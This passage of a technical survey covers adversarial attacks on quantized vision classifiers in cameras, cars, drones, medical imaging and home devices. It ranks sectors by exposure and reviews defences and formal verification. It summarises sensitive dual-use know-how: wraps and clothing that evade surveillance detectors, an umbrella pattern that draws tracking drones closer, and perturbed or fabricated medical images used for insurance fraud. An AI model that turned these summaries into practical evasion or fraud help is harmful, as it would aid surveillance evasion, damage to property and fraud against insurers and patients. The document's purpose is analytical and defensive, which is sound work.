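According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. The wrap therefore has to lower the confidence by more than 15 percentage points. Cox reports that the camera can take dozens of images of one passing vehicle, so the wrap may have to do this repeatedly. If a single confident detection is enough to record the car, a wrap that defeats each of 30 independent detections with 95% probability hides the car on only about 21% of passes. A wrap that usually works on still images could therefore often fail on the road.

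Carscoops also mentions no control for the car test, such as a plain black wrap over the same surfaces. Covering the windows hides features that a detector may rely on, whatever the covering looks like, so a control would show how much of the effect came from the pattern. The project apparently knows about this problem, because hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog article about the project's clothing designs, describes a solid black garment as the control in its digital evaluations.

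No independent group appears to have repeated the test. Donut Media was a partner in the project, and Swearingen has a financial interest in the result. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* reports that his Kickstarter campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August. According to Fast Company Middle East, he keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This also makes outside testing harder.

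The wrap is a plausible attack on a real commercial detector, but the evidence for how often it works is weak. It is also impractical because it blocks the driver's view through the windows and makes the car easy for people to recognize. Journalist Benn Jordan's transparent number-plate sticker is much less conspicuous. Carscoops reports that the sticker interferes with the software but people can still read the plate. On a Flock camera, the sticker would probably affect the plate reader on the server more than the detector on the device.

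### Patterns against person and face recognition

Clothing has a longer record of physical tests. In 2020, researchers printed a colourful rectangle on a T-shirt that hid the wearer from person detectors 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the training method, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems' blind spots*. At those rates, the shirt fools a detector in many individual frames but does not reliably hide a person throughout a video.

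The noRecognition project has since tested its designs on a detector from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras. Attacking a deployed network directly avoids the uncertainty about whether a pattern developed on a substitute will also work on the real one. In digital simulations, patterns that covered the whole garment prevented detection in 148 of 240 evaluations (61.7%), according to hamradio.my. The figure is the project's own, and a simulation leaves out much of what happens to fabric on a moving person.

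Live systems can behave quite differently from such simulations. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises against face recognition in real-life conditions and concluded that digital perturbations work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition. Even a pattern that works today may fail after the operator installs a new model, which is why Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) warns people not to rely on adversarial clothing.

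### Road vehicles

Anyone can reach a traffic sign, and one altered sign is visible to every car that passes. At least some of those cars run integer networks, including Teslas with the 8-bit accelerator described earlier. But few people would profit from a misread sign. The most likely attackers are vandals, people who want to harm a particular driver, and fraudsters who want to cause a crash.

In most cars on sale, the driver can correct the error, and a map or the memory of an earlier detection may also correct it. The same attack would be more likely to have consequences in a driverless car, where no driver would notice a missed sign. The best measurements on complete cars are still the tests in which attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign.

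Attackers can alter more than signs. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues applied a pattern to the whole scene around a person instead of to the person's clothes. In simulation, this reduced the share of people that a small YOLOv5 detector found by 43 percentage points, or by 35 points when ObjectSeeker, a defence against adversarial patches, was on. Missing a pedestrian is worse than misreading a speed limit, but a whole street would be hard to cover, and the physical experiments used a 70-inch monitor.

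### Aircraft and drones

In a test programme that ended in 2020, Airbus used onboard image recognition to taxi, take off and land an airliner automatically. An outsider would struggle to place a pattern on a runway, and airport staff would probably notice it. Pilots and other navigation instruments can also detect a recognition error. One error could kill hundreds of people, but an attacker has few opportunities to cause it. There appears to be no public information on whether the network used integer arithmetic.

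Small drones fly close to people who may want to interfere with them. Some follow a person automatically, using a vision network that has to run on a light, battery-powered computer. The network probably uses integer arithmetic, although manufacturers rarely publish the precision.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited the tracking software in drones that follow a person. They printed a pattern on an umbrella. When the person being followed opens it towards the drone, the software underestimates how large the person appears, so the drone flies closer to restore its usual distance. Someone could then catch the drone, or it could crash. They demonstrated the attack on commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir.

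In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2022) attacked a drone's depth estimation by shining lights into its stereo cameras. The software matched the wrong bright spots and reported an obstacle that was not there, at distances of up to 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. The attack could make a flying commercial drone stop suddenly or drift away. It targeted stereo matching rather than classification, but it changed the behaviour of a complete product, which few attacks on classifiers have done.

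If a drone's image classifier makes a mistake, a pilot watching the video can take over, but a drone flying itself beyond its pilot's view can rely only on its other sensors.

### Military recognition

A drone that loses its radio link must use an onboard computer to recognise the vehicle it is looking for. The people in that vehicle control its appearance and have a strong motive to change it. Human operators may check the classifier's output during surveillance, but not in the last seconds of an attack without a radio link. The numerical precision of fielded systems is seldom public, though limits on weight and power again favour integer arithmetic.

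In the civilian study *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) placed printed patterns on and around cars and photographed them from above. The patterns made the detector much less likely to find the cars. The team had access to the network when designing the patterns, which an enemy usually would not have.

Simpler deception may also work. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a US military test of a robot that engineers had trained to detect people using images of Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot was a prototype trained on a narrow set of images, so the story is poor evidence about current systems. But it suggests that an enemy without the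 network's weights could start with unusual shapes and movements, as well as the nets and decoys that armies already use.

### Medical imaging on hospital servers

Most of the debate about attacks on medical image classifiers concerns software that does not need quantization. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Clinic staff upload the images to a cloud server. The software then recommends either a referral to a specialist or another screening in 12 months, without requiring a specialist to interpret the images first.

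An outsider can hardly tamper with a patient's retina, but an insider could change individual pixels in the image file, because people and programs handle it on its way from the camera to the classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues tested such changes on full-precision classifiers they had built for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of all three from roughly 90% to zero.

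Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that health care gives people a strong financial reason to use adversarial attacks. If an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only when a classifier finds signs of cancer, a dishonest clinic could perturb a photograph of a harmless mole, obtain the approval and bill for the surgery. The clinic would already have the image, and some providers already exaggerate diagnoses to increase their payments.

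The threat of fraud is narrower than the financial incentive suggests, because a clinic has easier options than perturbing an image. It could submit another patient's photograph or falsify the diagnosis in the record. An insurer might detect a substituted photograph by recognising it as a duplicate or comparing it with earlier pictures of the same patient, whereas a perturbed image still shows the right mole and looks normal to a doctor. This advantage matters only if the insurer trusts the classifier but checks where the images come from.

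An experiment on lung scans strengthens the objection. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to add tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. Even after a warning, they misjudged 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also intercepted scans there by connecting a small device to its network. An attacker with that much access can deceive both the doctor and the software without designing a perturbation for a particular classifier.

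### Medical devices with onboard networks

Some medical classifiers run on small devices. Medios AI, for instance, analyses retinal photographs offline on a smartphone. A health worker holds the camera and the patient is present, so an outsider has little opportunity to change the image. Malicious software on the phone is a greater danger, and it could also change the final diagnosis directly.

Developers may have reasons to avoid integers even on a small device. Rehman and Shafique, who attacked classifiers of brain signals, also measured the classifiers' speed and power use on the Jetson computer. The 8-bit version of ShallowConvNet took 26% less time per input and used 21% less power, but the 8-bit version of EEGNet took about twice as long and used almost the same power. Part of EEGNet still ran in floating point, and converting data between formats probably added to the delay.

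Quantization barely changed either network's accuracy under attack, so it would probably not protect an embedded medical classifier. But the researchers changed the digital signals directly, and an attacker would first have to break into the device to do the same to a patient's signals.

### Factory inspection and robots

A typical inspection classifier looks for scratches or missing parts on a production line. If the camera uses Google's Edge TPU, the network has to run in 8 bits. Outsiders rarely get near the line, but a supplier controls the parts that arrive there and could profit if defective ones pass. But the supplier would also have to avoid being caught by later tests or customer complaints, and falsifying a quality certificate would usually be simpler.

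No attack on a working inspection line appears to be public. The closest evidence is Costa and Pinto's digital attacks on their coffee-plant classifier, but those attacks did not have to work on a moving part under factory lighting.

Industrial robots often have laser scanners or light curtains that stop the machine when a person comes too close. These sensors do not depend on the image classifier, so fooling the classifier is more likely to damage goods than to injure someone. A mobile robot that relies mainly on cameras has less protection.

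### Home devices

Doorbell cameras face the street, so a burglar can choose what to put in front of them. A low-cost person detector may run entirely in 8 bits on a microcontroller. Costa and Pinto's digital transfer attack defeated such a network almost completely, but there appears to be no comparably strong physical test on these small networks. The T-shirt experiments used larger detectors.

A burglar gains if a security camera misses an alert, but can get the same result by covering the lens. Other attackers may prefer to take over the whole device. In 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted insults through their speakers, without needing to deceive a classifier. Weaknesses in the classifier and in the device's security both last longer when updates are slow or absent.

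### A ranking by exposure

The ratings below combine the evidence above with judgement. "High" always means more exposed or more harmful. The sectors are in order of exposure, which does not include the harm per error.

| Sector | Outsider's access | Someone gains | Errors go unchecked | Slow updates | Harm per error | Integers on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and number-plate cameras | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Likely for detection |
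| Military recognition | High | High | Medium | Unknown | High | Likely |
| Small drones | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Likely |
| Road vehicles | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Yes, in some cars |
| Home devices | High | Low | Medium | High | Low | Yes, on many small chips |
| Medical imaging on servers | Low, except for insiders | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Not needed |
| Factory inspection and robots | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes, on some chips |
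| Medical devices with onboard networks | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Sometimes |
| Crewed aircraft | Low | Low | Low | High | High | Unknown |

Cameras rank first because people have an everyday reason to avoid them and can alter their own cars and clothes. The motive is well documented, but the evidence that the car wrap works comes from one project's tests. Ranking military recognition second is almost entirely a judgement, since the public experiments used civilian detectors and a prototype robot.

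The rankings of drones and road vehicles are better supported because researchers tested complete products. They made commercial drones stop or fly closer, while most published sticker attacks failed on production cars. The studies used different attacks and had different aims, so their success rates cannot be compared directly. For the sectors ranked below road vehicles, the evidence comes mostly from digital attacks, and the ranking depends on how hard it is to reach the camera or the image file.

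Giving more weight to severity would move military recognition to first place and road vehicles to second. Number-plate cameras would fall to third or fourth because missing a car usually does little harm, although a false match can lead police to stop an innocent person. Crewed aircraft would rise only slightly, since even a catastrophic error adds little expected harm if almost nobody can cause it.

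If ease of attack counted more, small drones would probably rank first, because an umbrella is easier to use than a wrap that covers a car's windows. Home devices would overtake road vehicles, whose detectors have withstood most published attacks. An independent test of the car wrap, with many passes and a plain wrap for comparison, could also change the order of the top sectors.

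## Defences that fit on embedded hardware

Small chips have little memory or time to spare for a defence that runs beside the classifier. Adversarial training is the most practical defence because it takes place before the network is installed on the device. It also has the best record against informed attackers. However, it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and the most robust networks are far too large for most embedded chips.

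### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training searches for weights that give a low loss on the most harmful permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\; \max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(w,\; x_n+\delta,\; y_n\big).$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $x_n$ and $y_n$ for a training image and its correct label, and $\ell$ for the loss. The developer chooses $w$ to minimize the loss that the attacker tries to maximize.

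Finding the exact maximum would take far too long, so the training program runs a short PGD attack on each image. Each step of the attack computes

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and "clip" moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one.

For example, an attack with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 might start from a stop-sign pixel with a red value of 180. If more red keeps raising the loss, the value climbs to 182, 184, 186 and 188, then stays there for the remaining steps. Every other pixel value also moves in whichever direction raises the loss. If these changes cut the network's probability for "stop sign" from 95% to 20%, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.05 to 1.61. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the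 loss on the altered image. The next time this image comes up, the program computes a new attack, because the old perturbation no longer suits the new weights.

Training against a seven-step attack takes seven gradient calculations on top of the usual one for the weights. Li and colleagues put the extra training time at sevenfold. The device still stores the same number of weights and performs the same multiplications as it would after ordinary training.

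Adversarial training makes the deployed network less accurate on unaltered images. At 8 bits, the normally trained ResNet20 of Li and colleagues correctly classified 92.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but none of the images attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained version correctly classified 77.0% of the unaltered images and 46.6% of the attacked ones. A likely reason for the lower accuracy on unaltered images is that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore faint patterns, which help it classify those images but are easy for an attacker to erase.

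The robust version makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 24% of the images. Few products face attacks that often, so adversarial training on such a small network makes sense mainly where a mistake under attack does much more harm than an ordinary one.

Adversarial training does not rely on secrecy. An attacker who has the weights can run PGD or AutoAttack directly on the model, so these standard attacks already test the defence against someone who knows about it. Other training methods can add further robustness, as Lin and colleagues found when they penalised how much each layer amplifies changes in its input.

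### The size of the most robust networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. By 2024, its leading entries had reached about 75% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255. Those networks have roughly 370 million and 200 million weights, respectively. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which tracks three of the CIFAR-10 results, lists a lower top score of 71.1%, for a WideResNet-70-16.

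Smaller networks can still be fairly robust. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces older leaderboard entries, including a PreActResNet-18 with 87.4% ordinary accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy. Its developers trained it with 100 million additional synthetic images, which do not increase the size of the finished network.

The sizes and operation counts below follow from the networks' standard designs.

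| Network | Weights | Memory at 8 bits | Multiply-accumulates per image | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.27 million | 0.3 MB | 0.04 billion | 46.6% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 11 MB | 0.6 billion | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 267 MB | 39 billion | 71.1% |

Only the ResNet20 figure comes from an 8-bit network. It was also measured with PGD, which is usually a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the real gap between the smallest and largest networks is probably wider than 24.5 points.

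Costa and Pinto rule out running a model with 2 million parameters on microcontrollers with a few megabytes of memory, which leaves only ResNet20. The PreActResNet-18 would fit in the 32 MB of fast memory on one of Tesla's accelerators, but the WideResNet would need more than eight times that much. A car's computer could keep the WideResNet's weights in slower memory and fetch them for every image, but this would take more time and energy.

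Speed is a further obstacle. A microcontroller that performs 200 million multiply-accumulates per second would need 0.2 seconds to classify a 32-by-32-pixel image with ResNet20, about 3 seconds with PreActResNet-18 and more than 3 minutes with the WideResNet. Larger images would take longer.

### How training explains the conflicting results

Li and colleagues traced much of the conflict over bit widths to differences in training. Using the same type of network, they varied whether quantization started from robust, ordinary or random weights. They also varied whether they retrained the network during quantization and, if so, whether they included attacked images.

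The table shows ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Starting weights | Retraining during quantization | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 92.0% / 0.0% | 87.9% / 0.0% |
| Robust | None | 77.0% / 46.6% | 76.2% / 47.8% |
| Robust | Clean images | 90.5% / 0.0% | 89.0% / 0.1% |
| Robust | Attacked images | 77.4% / 47.4% | 76.2% / 48.5% |
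| Random | Attacked images | 74.4% / 46.8% | 72.2% / 45.8% |
| Ordinary | Attacked images | 67.2% / 36.9% | 65.0% / 50.3% |

Reducing precision from 8 to 4 bits lowered robust accuracy by 1 percentage point when adversarial training started from random weights, but raised it by 13 points when adversarial training started from weights produced by ordinary training. A study that tried only one starting point could therefore find either trend, depending on which it used.

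Most differences between bit widths are only about 1 point, which chance variation in training could easily produce. The 50.3% robust accuracy is also suspicious, because it is the highest of all the networks but comes from the one with the lowest ordinary accuracy. Gradient masking could explain this, and a test with transferred images would help show whether it does.

The effect of retraining is much clearer. Retraining on clean images removed robustness, but retraining on attacked images preserved it. The safest procedure is therefore to train the full-precision model adversarially and then quantize it to 8 bits without retraining. If accuracy falls so far that the model needs retraining, the training data should include attacked images.

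Li and colleagues retrained a quantized network with less computation by training it to imitate a robust full-precision model, which avoids generating new attacks. Starting from robust weights, an 8-bit network reached 45.7% robust accuracy with only 1% of the training images and 48.2% with all of them. Starting from ordinary weights, it reached only 18.5%, so this method cannot replace the original adversarial training.

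*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) found that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to quantization at low bit widths. Giving selected layers extra bits restored much of the models' robustness. The 4-bit results above show no such loss of robustness, perhaps because Li and colleagues used a quantization method with finer steps where most of the values lie.

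### Six defences on microcontroller networks

Costa and Pinto tested four training methods and two ways of cleaning the image before classification. They applied each training method in full precision and then quantized the network to 16 and 8 bits.

Training defences include PGD adversarial training and a 2021 variant called Sinkhorn adversarial training. Ensemble adversarial training uses attacked images made on other networks. Defensive distillation trains a network on the class probabilities produced by another network instead of on plain labels.

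Feature squeezing, one of the cleaning methods, reduces the number of colour levels and smooths each pixel using its neighbours. For example, if one pixel changes from 120 to 128 while its neighbours stay near 120, taking the median of the group removes the change. If most of the neighbours also rise by 8, the median rises too and the perturbation remains. PixelDefend, the other cleaning method, uses a second neural network to make the image more like the training images.

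The table gives results for 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an image that causes the network to misclassify it. The Sinkhorn variant, which is not in the table, did slightly better overall than PGD adversarial training.

| Defence | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | Network used to make the attack | Extra work on the device |
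|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 9.8% | 5.6% | Undefended | None |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 65.7% | 5.0% | Defended | None |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 8.2% | 4.0% | Defended | None |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 73.2% | 18.0% | Defended | None |
| Feature squeezing | 83.0% | 70.6% | 71.4% | Undefended | Image filter |
| Pixel Defend | 84.9% | 55.2% | 58.6% | Undefended | Network with over 2 million weights |

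Feature squeezing appears to work best in Costa and Pinto's comparison, but its test was easier than the one for retrained networks. Costa and Pinto tested each retrained network on new attack images made using its full-precision version. They tested feature squeezing and the other cleaning methods only on images made to fool undefended networks, so the attacker did not know about the cleaning. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated Pixel Defend, another cleaning method, in 2018 with an attack that took it into account.

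The AutoAttack perturbations averaged only about 0.003 per pixel value, so the 73.2% for PGD adversarial training is not comparable with the leaderboard results at 8/255.

A low score under Carlini-Wagner is less informative, because the attack can keep enlarging its change to the image until it succeeds. The size of that change is a better measure of the benefit of adversarial training. The average total change rose from 0.26 on the undefended network to 0.66 on the one with PGD adversarial training.

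Feature squeezing failed on the larger photographs of coffee plants. At 8 bits, accuracy was 96.9% on ordinary images, but only 14.4% under AutoAttack and 15.2% under Carlini-Wagner. Costa and Pinto attribute this to image size, because attacks on larger images alter more pixels and leave the smoothing filter with few unaltered pixels to draw on. But image size may not be the main reason, since AutoAttack also changed each value by about 0.007 on average, more than twice as much as on CIFAR-10.

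On person detection, the filter kept accuracy at 95.3% under AutoAttack. This result needs checking, because accuracy on ordinary images rose from 91.0% without the filter to 96.6% with it, and smoothing an image should not normally improve a classifier's accuracy that much.

Costa and Pinto conclude that a defence that works in full precision also works after quantization, but that the reverse is not always true. Against the Square attack with a limit on total change, a network trained with defensive distillation kept 50% accuracy in full precision and 80% at 8 bits. They attribute the difference to quantization and the defence combined, but it is more likely that rounding stalled the attack, as it did on the undefended networks. GeoDA, another gradient-free attack, reduced the same 8-bit network's accuracy to 3%.

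The training methods add no memory or delay on the device. Feature squeezing suits Arm Cortex-M microcontrollers that have hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic, but PixelDefend is too large for them. Costa and Pinto suggest combining feature squeezing with adversarial training and expect little overhead, but they did not measure the delay.

### Training against patches

A patch attack is the digital counterpart of a sticker: it changes only a small area of the image, but by any amount.

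Quantization offers little protection against adversarial patches. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* tested patches made on a full-precision ResNet-56 against quantized versions of the network. A 6-by-6-pixel patch, which covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, succeeded 86.4% of the time at 32 bits, 83.2% at 8 bits and 73.1% at 2 bits. At 8 bits, rotating the patch by 30 degrees lowered its success rate only slightly, to 80.7%.

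Their defence, QADT-R, trains the network on images that contain patches. It builds each training image as

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = Q_b(x)\odot(1-M) + Q_b(p)\odot M,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $p$ is the patch, and $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. $Q_b$ rounds values to $b$ bits, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The training program draws the bit width at random from 2, 4, 5, 8 and 32, so that the network does not adapt to a single precision. It also adds random noise to the gradients.

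The researchers compared QADT-R with ordinary patch training, which uses a fixed precision. The table shows the results for a ResNet-54 on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar patches had shapes, sizes or quantization settings not used in training.

| Bits | Ordinary accuracy, patch training | Ordinary accuracy, QADT-R | Familiar patches succeed, patch training | Familiar patches succeed, QADT-R | Unfamiliar patches succeed, patch training | Unfamiliar patches succeed, QADT-R |
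|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.2% | 87.9% | 51.4% | 28.5% | 77.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 | 84.6% | 84.3% | 46.7% | 24.2% | 73.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 77.2% | 43.2% | 20.5% | 67.8% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 75.1% | 39.7% | 19.3% | 65.3% | 21.0% |

QADT-R's main advantage is against unfamiliar patches, which succeeded 47 percentage points less often at 8 bits. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they succeeded 31.6% of the time against an 8-bit ResNet-34 trained with QADT-R and 73.7% of the time against one with ordinary patch training.

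The researchers report that ordinary accuracy fell by less than 2%. This is true of the 8-bit ImageNet network, whose accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.3%, but the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.8% to 84.3%.

The effect of precision is also unclear. In the table, patches succeed less often as the number of bits falls, but in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the complete defence, their success rate rose from 24.8% at 32 bits to 31.3% at 2 bits. In the same experiment at 8 bits, removing the gradient noise weakened the defence least, raising the patches' success rate from 26.5% to 29.4%. The rate rose to 31.9% without the random bit widths and to 36.8% without the quantized patches.

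No one has reported testing QADT-R against patches designed specifically to overcome it. Such a test matters because the gradient noise, which is meant to make attacks harder to optimise, could simply be masking gradients.

Another experiment in the same study shows signs of masking. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, a normally trained network scored 3.2% in full precision, while a version with quantization-aware training scored 52.6%. Li and colleagues found essentially no robustness in such networks at almost the same budget.

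The patches were digital, so a developer who wants protection against stickers would need to repeat the test with printed patches and a camera. The finished network needs no extra component on the device, but the researchers did not report its memory use or delay.

### Repairing a quantized network

Ordinary disturbances such as noise and poor contrast can also cause mistakes, and a small correction may be enough to reduce some of them. The method in *Recti-Q* leaves the quantized network unchanged and adds a correction to its last layer:

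$$z = \Big(W_q + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)u.$$

Here $u$ holds the inputs to the last layer, $W_q$ its quantized weights and $z$ the class scores. $A$ and $B$ are small trainable matrices, $r$ controls their size, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For ImageNet, the researchers trained $A$ and $B$ on 5% of the ordinary training images and no corrupted ones.

The table shows the accuracy of DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet pictures with the most severe level of corruption.

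| Corruption | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 39.5% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.2% | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| Shot noise | 30.4% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Impulse noise | 32.8% | 28.9% | 29.2% |

The correction recovered almost half of the accuracy lost on low-contrast images, but only 7% to 10% of the loss on the three kinds of noise. Changing the last layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have lost. With 2-bit weights, average accuracy on these corruptions rose from 0.21% to 0.33%.

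Quantization reduced DeiT-Small from 84.2 MB to 26.2 MB, and the correction added about 0.3 MB. The researchers did not measure delay, but the correction needs about 90,000 multiply-accumulates, a tiny fraction of the network's total. They quantized only the weights, so the results do not apply directly to chips that also require integer activations.

A smaller version of the correction takes up 6 KB, so it is easy to send to devices already in use. On a test with seven classes, it recovered 0.8 of the 4.0 points that DeiT-Small had lost on sketches. The largest version recovered just over 1 point but used about 25,000 weights, while the whole last layer has fewer than 3,000. For a classifier with few classes, retraining that layer could be simpler and take less space.

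*Recti-Q* tests its correction only on natural corruptions and changes of image style, so its effectiveness against deliberate attacks is unproven. An attacker with access to the device's weights could include the correction when computing gradients.

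## Proving that an integer network is robust

A classifier that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. A proof of robustness covers every change to an image within a set limit, including changes nobody has tried. Researchers have proved robustness for small 8-bit networks that read handwritten digits. The networks in cars are far too large for exact proof methods, and each proof covers only small pixel changes to one image.

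### The property to prove

For an image $x$ and a radius $r$, counted in steps of pixel value, the property is

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le r \text{ at every pixel value } i.$$

There are far too many permitted images to test one by one, so a verifier has to reason about all of them at once.

In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) define a verification method as sound if it never declares a vulnerable network robust, and complete if it recognises every robust network. A program that answered "unknown" for every image would be sound but useless, and one that answered "robust" for every image would be complete but dangerous. Exact methods are both sound and complete, though they may run out of time before reaching an answer.

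The proof also has to follow the integer arithmetic, since rounding can break a property that the full-precision model satisfies.

### Two neurons as a solver query

Henzinger and colleagues describe an integer neuron in three steps. It multiplies the inputs $x_j$ by the weights $w_j$ and adds the bias $b$. It then shifts the sum right by $k$ binary digits, rounding down, and clips the result to the permitted range:

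$$s = \sum_j w_j x_j + b, \qquad t = \lfloor s \cdot 2^{-k} \rfloor, \qquad y = \max\big(0,\ \min(2^N - 1,\ t)\big).$$

Suppose one neuron computes the score for "stop" with weights of 3 and −2, a bias of 5, a right shift of two bits (which divides by 4) and outputs from 0 to 15. For inputs of 10 and 6, the sum is 30 − 12 + 5 = 23. Dividing by 4 gives 5.75, which is rounded down to a score of 5. A second neuron computes the score for "yield" from the same inputs with weights of 2 and −2, a bias of 8 and the same shift. Its sum is 16 and its score is 4, so "stop" has the higher score and is the label.

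If an attacker may change each input by 1, a successful attack is a set of whole numbers that satisfies all of these conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&9 \le x_1 \le 11, \qquad 5 \le x_2 \le 7,\\
&4\,y_{\text{stop}} \;\le\; 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5 \;\le\; 4\,y_{\text{stop}} + 3,\\
&4\,y_{\text{yield}} \;\le\; 2x_1 - 2x_2 + 8 \;\le\; 4\,y_{\text{yield}} + 3,\\
&y_{\text{yield}} \ge y_{\text{stop}}.
\end{aligned}$$

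The first line limits the attacker. The next two reproduce the division and rounding, and the last requires the wrong class to win or tie. No line is needed for clipping because both scores always stay between 0 and 15 here.

The solver finds no numbers that meet these conditions, which proves that the network is robust to these changes. There are only nine possible inputs, so it is easy to check by hand that "stop" always leads by 1 or 2 points. If the attacker may change each input by 4, the solver can return a counterexample, such as inputs of 6 and 2, for which both classes score 4. A query for a real network has conditions like these for every neuron.

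Treating the sum as an exact whole number is usually justified. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) calculates that a 32-bit register can add up to 131,071 products of 8-bit integers, in any order, without overflowing. Some x86 processors first add pairs of products in a 16-bit format, which can be too small to hold the result, so a developer has to check which method the target processor uses.

### Bounding the scores with intervals

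A faster method computes only the lowest and highest values each neuron can reach. In the example, the "stop" neuron's sum is 23 for the original inputs. Changing both inputs by 1 can move the sum by at most 3 + 2 = 5, so it lies between 18 and 28. The score then lies between 4 and 7. The "yield" sum lies between 12 and 20, which gives a score between 3 and 5.

The method proves robustness only when the lowest "stop" score is above the highest "yield" score. Here those scores are 4 and 5, so it cannot reach a verdict even though the label is safe. The "stop" score is lowest for inputs of 9 and 7, while the "yield" score is highest for inputs of 11 and 5. The inputs cannot take both pairs of values at once, but the intervals do not capture that the two scores depend on the same inputs. This loss of information accumulates from layer to layer.

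Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges makes the intervals more precise. If the first input is 9 and the second is 5 or 6, "stop" always scores 5 and "yield" scores at most 4, so the classification can't change within that range. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a complete method. Whenever the intervals overlap, the program runs PGD on that range to look for a real counterexample, and splits the range again if it finds none. An integer network has a finite number of inputs, so the program must eventually finish, but with hundreds of pixels that could take impractically long.

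### How hard the problem is in theory

For idealized networks, which compute with exact numbers, verification is NP-complete if the requirements are linear inequalities. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". In verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists, and a computer can check a proposed one by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

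Henzinger and colleagues proved that verification is PSPACE-hard for integer networks with bit-vector specifications, which can state requirements about individual bits of the output. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems. They suggested that this hardness partly explains why verifiers for integer networks could handle only much smaller networks than verifiers for idealized networks could.

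The result does not apply to a finished 8-bit classifier, according to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. They proved that verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete with either kind of specification. The problem is harder when it consists of a full-precision network and a separate number of bits to use, because the number one million takes only seven digits to write, but a single network input in that format is a million bits long.

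Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to bit-vector specifications rather than to quantization, but by their own results it arises only when those specifications are combined with a separately stated bit width. Robustness needs only linear inequalities, so in theory it belongs to the same complexity class for integer networks as for idealized ones. In practice, integer networks may still take longer to verify. Huang and colleagues compared four networks with their quantized versions and found more undecided queries for the quantized ones.

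### Three speed-ups for the solver

Henzinger and colleagues made the solver's task easier in three ways, the first two of which start from interval analysis:

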